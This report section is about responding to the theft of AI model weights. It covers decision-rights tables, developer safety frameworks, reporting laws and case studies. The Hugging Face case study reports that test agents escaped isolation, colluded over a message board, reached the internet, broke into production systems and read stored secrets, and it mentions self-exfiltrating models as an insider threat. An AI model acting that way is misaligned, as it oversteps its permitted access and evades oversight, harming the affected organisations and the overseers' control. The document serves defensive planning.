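The table below is a proposal, not an accepted standard. The last column gives the nearest published support for each row, but none of these sources sets the time limits. The limit on cutting egress follows from the transfer times, and the other limits are judgements that a company should test in exercises. Each limit starts when the evidence reaches the person who decides. If that person does not answer within five minutes, the deputy takes over. For cutting egress, staff should call both people at the same time.

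| Decision | Who decides | Deputy | Time limit | Evidence needed | Reversibility | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a suspected weight compromise | On-call incident commander | Second on-call commander | 10 minutes | One trigger from the written list | Easy to withdraw | Nelson and colleagues, on declaring from assumed facts |
| Cut egress | Software for unapproved destinations, otherwise any on-call responder | Provider's duty officer | Seconds for software, 5 minutes for people | An unapproved transfer, or a checkpoint read with no matching job | Easy | O'Brien and colleagues, on automation |
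| Revoke keys and credentials | On-call incident commander | On-call key engineer | 15 minutes | A link between the account or key and the suspicious activity | Easy, though some jobs may fail | *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, on rapid revocation |
| Pause training | Incident commander | Head of security | 30 minutes | Signs of tampering or malicious code, and a probability above C/L | Partial, because lost computing time is gone | Gekker and colleagues, on authority for disruptive actions |
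| Stop serving customers | Head of security | Incident commander | 1 hour | Signs that the intruder can reach the inference servers | Partial, because customers may suffer harm meanwhile | Nelson and colleagues, on leadership's role |
| Call in outside responders | Incident commander | Forensic lead | 2 hours | A suspected insider, or more systems than the team can search | Partial, because outsiders will have seen sensitive systems | *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, on vetted experts |
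| Tell government | General counsel, through the government liaison | Chief executive | 4 hours, or sooner if the law requires | Suspected theft of a model with dangerous abilities | None, but staff can send corrections | Nelson and colleagues, on designated contacts |
| Tell partners | Incident commander | Head of security | 1 hour for providers, 4 hours for others | A copy or shared system at risk | None, but staff can send corrections | Nelson and colleagues, on affected third parties |
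| Declare the theft confirmed | Head of security, on the forensic lead's written finding | Chief executive | 24 hours for a first ruling | Transfer records, or the model in someone else's hands | Hard, because others will act on it | No direct source |
| Resume | Head of security, forensic lead and system owner, all agreeing | A named alternate for each | None | Cause fixed, credentials replaced and systems checked | Poor, because a mistake may let the intruder back in | Nelson and colleagues, on checking restored systems, and *Who Can Say No?*, on a single veto |

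The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. The table gives that decision to the head of security because a shutdown can hurt customers and does not affect a stolen copy. The coalition also advises getting leadership's approval at key stages of recovery, which fits the stricter rule for resuming.

### Whether to delegate in advance

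Under this proposal, a fairly junior person can cut off a data centre at night without asking anyone. The main argument for this is speed, and O'Brien and colleagues add that staff can act quickly only if they know in advance which decisions are theirs. A written rule also protects the person on duty. If they cut a link under the rule and the alarm turns out to be false, they have still done their job. Without the rule, they may have to defend the choice to an angry executive.

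There are also good arguments against letting on-call responders shut down a model under preset rules. A responder has incomplete information and may not know that a hospital depends on the service. O'Brien and colleagues note that shutting down a model could cause deaths or serious economic harm in some industries. An attacker who learns the rules could also trigger them deliberately to disrupt the company or distract its staff. An abrupt cutoff would also alert the intruder, ending any chance of learning more by watching them.

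The last argument is weak while weights are leaving the network, because whatever investigators learn is unlikely to justify losing a complete copy of the model. It is stronger when an intruder has reached the network but not the weights. The concern about customers is a reason to delegate only some decisions. Cutting egress from a checkpoint store need not interrupt the service if customers' traffic uses a separate path. A senior person should decide whether to stop the service itself, because that would affect customers directly.

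A time limit on the delegated power reduces some of the remaining risk. An egress cut by an on-call responder could lapse after two hours unless the commander renews it. The responder then only has to decide quickly on a two-hour cut, and the commander, who is more senior and has better information by then, decides whether to extend it. A lapse would be dangerous if it happened only because the commander was unreachable, so the deputy also has to be able to renew the cut.

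### Whether the training team should have a say

The owner of a training run has an interest in keeping it going, because a pause costs the owner money and may delay a launch, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Even an honest owner is likely to underestimate p and overestimate C. O'Brien and colleagues point out that competition adds to this pressure, since a company that stops may fall behind one that doesn't. The person who decides whether to stop should therefore not report to the run's owner.

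Separating the responder from the run's owner also has drawbacks. The owner may be able to explain an odd checkpoint read in a minute, while a responder who doesn't understand the run may interrupt it at a bad time. Security teams have a bias too, and may stop runs too readily because they take the blame for a theft but rarely bear the consequences of a needless pause.

The best compromise is to let the owner object to a pause but not block it. The commander phones the owner before pausing a run, listens for a few minutes and records any objection. If the owner doesn't answer, the commander goes ahead. After the incident, someone outside both teams reviews the pause and its cost, which gives responders a reason to be careful. The owner has to agree to a restart but cannot order one alone. That gives the owner less power than Kral's handbook does.

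A start-up with a dozen engineers may not be able to separate the roles. It could give the power to stop a run to a board member or a contracted response firm, as long as whoever holds it can be reached at night.

### When a responder may be the thief

The people who know how to investigate a checkpoint store often have read access to it. If one of them copied the weights, the usual response would put the suspect in the incident channel, with a full view of the evidence and possibly the ability to delete it.

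Thiergart and colleagues recommend dual authorisation for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and want two people present in areas where such models may be stored or used. These rules make it harder for one insider to steal the weights. A developer should still let one responder order an emergency stop, such as cutting egress, because finding a second person would delay it, though a malicious responder could use that power to cause an outage. Restarts should require two approvals, because a malicious responder who could approve one alone could let an accomplice back in.

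Before opening the incident channel, the commander should compare the list of responders with the access records for the affected weights. Anyone whose account shows suspicious activity should hand over to a deputy and lose access to the evidence until the forensic lead clears them. The company should treat this as routine, because an intruder may have stolen an innocent person's account. If the records point to the commander or the head of security, the general counsel should take charge and report to the board.

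When the company suspects an insider, lawyers and human resources should join the response before anyone questions the employee. The investigators also need a way to communicate that the suspect cannot monitor, which may mean phones and accounts outside the company's systems.

Excluding people who had access to the stolen file from the response can leave too few experts. If only 15 people understand the storage system and five of them had access, the company loses a third of its specialists. Outside responders can fill part of the gap, and an excluded engineer can still answer written questions without seeing the evidence.

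The suspect may also be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out of a network as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first revision has no measures specific to it. A developer that uses AI agents in its response team should check the agents' accounts the same way it checks its employees' accounts.

### An alert at 02:10

In this invented case, a developer stores a two-terabyte checkpoint behind a one-gigabit-per-second link. At 02:04 a backup account starts sending data to a cloud provider that the company uses. Software does not block the transfer because the provider is on the approved list. At 02:10 the on-call responder gets an alert that the account read the checkpoint without a matching job.

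The responder confirms that no backup is due and cuts egress at 02:14, by which time about 75 gigabytes have left. If the responder had waited for approval until an hour after the alert, about 495 gigabytes would have left, nearly enough for a four-bit version of the whole model.

At 02:18 the on-call commander declares a suspected weight compromise. By 02:25 she has disabled the backup account and stopped the release of the model's decryption keys. Ten minutes later, she asks the cloud provider to preserve its logs and freeze the account that received the data. She lets training continue because she has no sign that anyone has interfered with the run, and pausing it now would prevent little harm.

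At 04:00, the forensic lead finds that the intruder also had administrator access to the scheduler and could have placed code in any job. The commander phones the owner of the training run, who wants to wait until morning. The commander records the objection, has engineers save a final checkpoint to a quarantined store, and pauses the run at 04:20. The head of security keeps the customer-facing service online because it runs on a separate network with no trace of the intruder.

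At 05:00 the forensic lead notices that one of the responders approved the backup account's access nine days earlier. The responder may have done nothing wrong, but he hands over to his deputy and leaves the channel. The commander calls in an outside firm the company has already vetted, and tells the lawyers and human resources. At 06:00, within the four-hour limit, the general counsel authorises the government liaison to report a suspected theft. The liaison says that 75 gigabytes of data have left and that nobody yet knows what they contain.

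The provider's logs show that someone downloaded the data before the freeze, but the intruder had encrypted it, so the team cannot see what it contains. If it came straight from the original file, it amounts to less than 4 per cent of the model. If the intruder had spent the previous nine days compressing the model by a factor of at least 27, it could be a complete copy. The forensic lead writes "cannot tell". At 22:00 the head of security rules that the theft is unconfirmed but that the company will treat the model as taken, and the team begins to assess what a thief could do with it.

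By 02:10 the next morning, the run has been paused for almost 22 hours. If the cluster has 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, the pause has cost about $6.5 million. The owner asks to restart, and the head of security agrees, but the forensic lead has not finished checking the scheduler and refuses, so the run stays paused.

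## What developers have promised and what laws require

A developer can keep its plan for responding to weight theft in an internal playbook, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. This is mainly its safety framework, which describes how the developer will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The large developers' frameworks contain a good deal about preventing theft but very little about responding to it.

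### Promises to prevent theft and promises to respond

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks as they stood in December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorted the frameworks' contents under nine headings, none of which is about responding to an incident. Every company except South Korea's Naver describes how it protects its weights.

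Nine of the companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These conditions apply when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability before the company has adequate safeguards. A breach of the system storing the model's checkpoints would meet them only if managers took it as proof that the safeguards had failed, and by then the time for urgent decisions would have passed.

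In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic publicly promised to write internal procedures for several emergencies, including "responding to a security incident involving model weights". It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

Neither promise appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic probably removed the clause when it rewrote the policy in February. The current version still provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or deploy a model, but it states no role for that officer in an incident. Anthropic commits to delaying development in some circumstances, which depend on how far ahead its competitors are and how careful they are, but these do not include a breach.

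Much of Anthropic's current policy on weights is preventive. The company recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities, but states that it cannot promise to follow the recommendation alone. Anthropic itself intends to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This plan would also help investigators.

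Anthropic's policy, which sets out what the company considers best practice, no longer includes a voluntary promise to hold exercises for weight incidents. Anthropic may still be preparing for them, since it states in the policy that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. When it announced one of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, it said the framework covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents.

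OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and mentions a separate one for cybersecurity. Under the safety plan, staff assess whether an event is an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right internal teams. Response teams then contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then fixes the underlying problems and "may" hold a retrospective if it sees a need for one. This is weaker than the SANS cycle, which includes a review after every incident.

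A weight theft could fall under either of OpenAI's plans. It begins as a cybersecurity incident but becomes a safety incident if the model is dangerous. OpenAI does not explain which plan takes priority or who leads when both apply. If the plans have different leaders, the company needs to decide who is in charge before an alert, because the cybersecurity team will want to trace the intruder while the safety team needs to know which model was stolen.

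Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes a survey response in which OpenAI says it has escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. It also reports that OpenAI can quickly restore an earlier model worldwide, as it did when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. In November 2025 the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Later documents from two of these companies have made that finding partly out of date.

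The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the institute the fullest answer. It said it had a written emergency plan with an activation threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and that it had held at least one full live drill in the past year. These are the company's own claims about AI safety incidents in general, so they don't establish that it has rehearsed its response to a weight theft.

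| Developer and date of evidence | Responding to an incident | Halting work | Telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The 2025 promise of weight incident procedures and exercises is gone. A separate compliance framework covers safety incidents. | Delays development under conditions that depend on competitors | Shares threats through the Frontier Model Forum |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Two response plans, with response leads and on-call staff | Does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high | Reports where the law requires it, and shares threats through the Forum |
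| Google DeepMind, late 2025 | No incident reporting framework found | Conditions for halting deployment and development | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks, and shares threats through the Forum |
| Meta, late 2025 | No incident reporting framework found | Conditions for halting deployment and development | Shares threats through the Forum |
| xAI, late 2025 | No incident reporting framework found | Conditions for halting deployment only | No visible sharing with other companies |
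| Z.ai, late 2025 | Written plan, named commander, duty roster and a live drill | Can return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours | Has a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies |

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the most relevant of the arrangements for warning outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum's members agreed to share information about three things, including threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. A member whose weights had been stolen would therefore have a channel for warning some of its competitors, as Company C would have needed in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. The institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement.

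Google DeepMind's promise to governments has a different trigger. The company says only that it "aims" to share information with them when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The theft of such a model could easily create that risk, but someone would first have to recognize that during the incident.

### How one study graded the frameworks

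The most detailed assessment of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. They derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored twelve companies on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and explained every score. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

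The overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best answer to each question would score 54 per cent, little more than half of what the researchers consider desirable. They infer that companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

The study covers four subject areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Incident response is not among them. The nearest area is risk treatment, which includes "containment measures", but the study uses that term for security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from copying itself elsewhere. For an incident responder, containment starts after those controls have failed. A high score for containment measures would therefore be a reason to expect fewer thefts, but not a better response to one.

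| Developer | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The governance scores matter as much for a playbook as the treatment scores do. According to the study, most companies describe serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic documents a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Responders relying on a framework with these gaps would not know which steps are required or who can approve them, however good the company's encryption is.

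The scores reflect only whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was a good one. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with excellent unpublished procedures could score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise about weight incidents, so Anthropic's leading score does not describe its current policy.

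### What starts the legal clock

Since 2025, laws have given developers a reason to write some of this down. For each law, a playbook has to account for what triggers the duty to report, when the deadline starts, and what the report must contain.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state, within 15 days according to Anthropic. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

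That condition excludes almost every weight theft while a response could still help. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the complete weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and the developer has proof the next morning. Under this part of the definition, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it learned that somebody had used the stolen model to hurt someone. Another part covers harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, but it also applies only after the harm has happened.

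SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On a literal reading, this rule does not cover a fresh theft either, because a theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident.

There are reasons to define reportable incidents narrowly, but they don't justify excluding the confirmed theft of a dangerous model, which would be rare and which the authorities would want to know about at once. Intruders probe large companies constantly, and a state office that received a report of every suspicious file access would soon stop reading the reports. A central collection of reports about weakly protected models would also interest thieves. These are reasons to leave out minor events and to protect the reports.

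Anthropic, one of the companies subject to SB 53, published proposals for legislation in June 2026 that define a critical safety incident to include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt (Anthropic, 2026). The definition also includes deliberate, malicious modification. It is narrower than SB 53 in leaving out unauthorised access without copying or alteration. If no one was hurt, an intruder who reached the checkpoint store and left no proof of a transfer would fall outside both definitions.

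The European rules cover more. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute summarises the Code's reporting deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured.

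The Code is less clear about a theft that the company suspects but can't prove. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved in a breach is enough under its wording, but a company could argue that a strange checkpoint read is not a serious breach until someone shows that data left. If an intruder has held administrator credentials for the checkpoint store, it is at least as natural to read the Code as treating that as a serious breach already, so a signatory that waits for proof is taking a legal risk.

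New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer operating in both states and in Europe would do best to write one procedure around the shortest limit. The rules that the Future of Life Institute lists for Chinese developers have a different aim. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, a duty that does not obviously apply to a stolen checkpoint.

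The table shows what the developer would have to do under the two sets of rules at each stage, from the theft of a dangerous model through the response.

| Moment | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Stage that supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff declare a suspected compromise, with no proof of copying | Nothing | Unclear, though the five days may have started | Identification: what staff noticed, and when |
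| The forensic lead confirms the theft | Nothing, if nobody has been hurt | First report within five days of awareness | Identification and containment: which model, which copies and what staff have done |
| The investigation continues | Nothing | An update every four weeks | Containment and eradication: the intruder's route and the root cause |
| The developer learns that the stolen model has contributed to a death or injury | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | The duty already exists, and the next update should include the harm | Recovery: what the owner of the continuing watch has found |
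| The company considers the incident resolved | Nothing further | Final report within 60 days | Lessons learned: the full timeline and corrective measures |

Neither set of rules counts its deadlines from the company's own declaration. In the earlier example of a theft at night, the head of security made a ruling almost 20 hours after the alert, and a regulator could reasonably count from the alert. The playbook should therefore have staff record when each person saw each piece of evidence, and the general counsel should calculate the deadlines from the earliest entry. The four-hour limit for telling government proposed in the decision-rights table would comfortably meet all of these deadlines.

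Reporting deadlines can also distort the response. If a finding of "confirmed" starts the deadline, managers have a reason to prefer "unconfirmed" for another week, and a team that fears the paperwork may delay declaring an incident. Having the forensic lead record what the evidence shows, and a lawyer separately decide what the company must report, reduces this temptation.

#### What the reports have to contain

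A report under the Code must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part, the corrective measures and the root cause. Responders will know only some of this after five days. A developer can prepare a first-report form that allows "not yet known" in every field, so that staff do not delay the report to finish the investigation. The Code also requires signatories to keep the documents for at least five years, which is longer than many companies keep network logs.

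Signatories must also look outside the company for evidence of incidents by following news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving customers and third parties a clear way to report problems. This is useful for detecting weight theft, because the first sign may be a stranger noticing that an unfamiliar service answers exactly like the developer's model. Whoever reads those reports needs to know how to reach the on-call incident commander.

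The last deadline, for a final report 60 days after "resolution", is the hardest to apply. If a company waited for every stolen copy to disappear, it would have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely. It could instead file the final report once it has met the five closure conditions proposed for recovery after theft, and name in that report the person who will continue monitoring and the events that would reopen the case.

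#### Why a legal duty can make promises vaguer

Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation of its own published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised to cut egress within five minutes would risk a fine whenever a responder took longer, while a promise to respond "as appropriate" would carry very little risk.

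The law therefore encourages companies to publish a framework but to include as little as possible that a court could check. For example, OpenAI says in its description of its response plan that staff triage, investigate, escalate and remediate incidents "as appropriate", and it gives no time limits. Legislators could weaken the incentive to be vague by requiring a few specifics, such as a yearly exercise and a named incident commander, while leaving operational time limits in the confidential playbook.

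### How much silence proves

Developers have good reasons to keep a playbook secret. An intruder who knew what size of transfer triggers an alarm could stay below it, and one who knew the on-call roster could strike when the least experienced person was on duty. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described response playbooks for automated alerts and decoy files that look like model weights, meant to expose anyone who accesses them. The decoys would be useless if their names were public. The company called the plans non-binding and said it had withheld some details.

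The available evidence also shows that frameworks are a poor guide to what developers have prepared. OpenAI described its on-call rotations and response leads in its survey answer but not in its framework. Z.ai gave the most complete account of an emergency plan, yet SaferAI's researchers list it, under its former name Zhipu AI, among six companies that had promised to publish a framework but had not.

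Security is a weaker reason to withhold some facts about a response plan than others. A thief gains nothing from learning that a company has an incident commander, held a drill in March and will tell the government within a day. Z.ai disclosed facts of each kind, though not the date of its drill. When a developer doesn't disclose even these facts, most likely either its lawyers advised caution or it has little to disclose, and an outsider can't tell which.

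An outside auditor could review a company's playbook in confidence and publish only a conclusion. OpenAI already reports certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful evidence that a security programme exists, but they are general schemes, and a company could pass them even if its response plans covered stolen laptops but not stolen models.

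Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. While version 2.2 was in force, a reviewer could have asked to see the procedures for a weight incident and the record of an exercise. Anthropic has since dropped the clause covering these, so a reviewer checking the company against its policy no longer has a reason to ask for them.

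A more useful audit would test the response. One night, without warning the staff on duty, the auditor could introduce a harmless file that looks like a checkpoint and start copying it out. The auditor would time how long staff took to notice, cut the connection and reach someone with authority over the training run. The published result could be a single page with the date, the broad findings and whether the company had fixed the faults from the previous test. The auditor would never need access to the real weights, so the audit would not add another person who could steal them.

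## What reported incidents show

Reported incidents are better evidence of what people manage to do after a theft than safety frameworks and laws, which set out what a developer should do. The most important incident for a weight playbook would be an intruder stealing a frontier developer's closed weights, but as of early October 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no such case up to December 2025.

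This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a developer may never notice a theft and may have no legal duty to report one.

Other incidents provide some of the missing evidence. Companies have lost AI trade secrets and less sensitive weights, and these cases show what a developer can still do after a loss. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations during tests, and the companies involved in the largest case published detailed accounts of their response.

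### Leaked models and a trade secret trial

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People then shared them over BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to copies, which made the weights harder to find, but there was no central server to shut down. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

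In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described Miqu as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

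Alarms on the developers' own networks would probably not have caught either leak, because both developers had chosen to send the weights to outsiders. The Mistral case supports keeping a register of weights that includes compressed versions and partners' copies. If each recipient's copy carries a different watermark, investigators may be able to tell which one leaked. Both companies could respond fairly calmly because neither model was dangerous by today's standards, and Mistral's was already out of date.

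In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files were designs and documents describing the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said Ding had copied them to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022.

According to the indictment, Google noticed further uploads in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted any company information in his possession. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The company suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. Google could still preserve evidence and help the FBI. Ding was convicted more than two years later, but the conviction could not establish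 that no copies remained.

Some of the records Google needed were about 19 months old when it looked for them. A developer that deletes its access logs after 90 days could not have done the same search. The signed statement also shows why a partner's written promise to delete its copy of a model is poor evidence that the copy is gone.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tests called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to exchange messages on a message board. They got onto the internet through weaknesses in shared software and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200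 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The responders at Hugging Face knew none of this. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company could say only that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 27 July it released a detailed timeline. The company counted about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline's summary as quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

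#### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts. The company credits this system with detecting the intrusion by linking several signals.

The later timeline is less flattering, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the alerts' priority as they should have, and the signals were not connected in time. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals late. The case is therefore good evidence that AI triage can find an intrusion, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly.

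The weekend timing may have made the incident worse. By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

About 58 hours passed between the agents' first confirmed access to Hugging Face's internal data and their last recorded action. Copying a two-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, so a weight theft at that speed would have finished before the response ended.

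#### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for a team to read by hand in a useful time. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

The team first submitted large amounts of real attack code to frontier models for analysis through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's, and noze names them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

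The quality of the analysis determined how much the company could repair. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The team found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. If it had replaced only the credentials from the simple search, three-quarters of the stolen credentials might have kept working.

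Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A company could instead arrange special access with a commercial provider in advance, which would cost less than keeping hardware ready and might give it a better model. But investigators would still be sending live credentials to another company, so hosted access is better as a backup.

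A frontier developer can turn off the filters on its own models, but an intruder may have tampered with those models, or the models may have caused the incident. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits. A playbook for compromised weights should therefore name a second model, from another developer, that has been tested on old attack logs. It should also reserve isolated accelerators and require people to check a sample of the model's findings.

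#### Containment, repair and integrity checks

The last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access on 13 July. While stopping the attack, the team also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Investigators relied heavily on these logs to reconstruct what had happened. The table below sorts the main facts by stage of the SANS cycle.

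| Stage | What happened at Hugging Face | Value for a weight playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The team had no tested model of its own ready for the analysis. | High. A developer can fix this in advance. |
| Identification | AI triage linked several signals, but late. | High. A late link could cost the whole model. |
| Containment | Staff cut network access and recovered the attacker's logs. | High. The same action interrupts a copy in progress. |
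| Eradication | Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt compromised machines and revoked credentials. They also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. | High for removing the intruder, none for copies already taken. |
| Recovery | Staff checked public models, datasets and software for tampering. | High after tampering, low after theft. |
| Lessons learned | The company tightened controls on its clusters and published a timeline. | High. Other defenders could learn from it within weeks. |

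During these stages, while it was still working out whether customers' data was affected, Hugging Face told the police, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. It later found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests.

The integrity checks matter most for weight tampering, because many people run models that Hugging Face distributes. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. According to noze, Hugging Face's published software packages matched their expected fingerprints, and a review found no unauthorised changes to the company's source code, although the agents had been able to write to it.

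OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives a slightly different account of the source code. It states that agents changed a private repository and proposed an edit, which set off an automated process. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted without the edit reaching any release. The accounts may differ because the review covered what remained afterwards. Checking only a file's current state can miss a change that an intruder made and then reversed, so a developer checking its checkpoints should examine the write history as well as the current hashes.

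### How OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. It reports that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

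On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software store. They took it offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the incident response leaders had not grasped the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

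How harshly to judge this depends partly on hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed signals, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) places the fault in the response. OpenAI describes a rare combination of circumstances, including previously unknown software flaws, but accepts that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. The decision on 7 July is harder to defend, because the company knew by then that the tests had led to an administrator-level compromise, and it restarted them within two days.

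The alert on 27 June also complicates the argument for delegating power to junior staff. The people on call could have recommended a stop but advised against it. Staff with the authority to act may see no reason to use it, so a playbook also needs triggers that require action. Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted for serious alerts about its models' behaviour, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

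#### From a customer's question to a match

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys, and taken control of an underlying machine.

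The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's responders had found among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery through already revoked credentials his favourite detail. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

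Seven days passed between the agents' last recorded action and OpenAI's identification of them. Each company held half of the evidence, and they combined it through a request about passwords. Two additions to a playbook for compromised weights could have shortened the delay.

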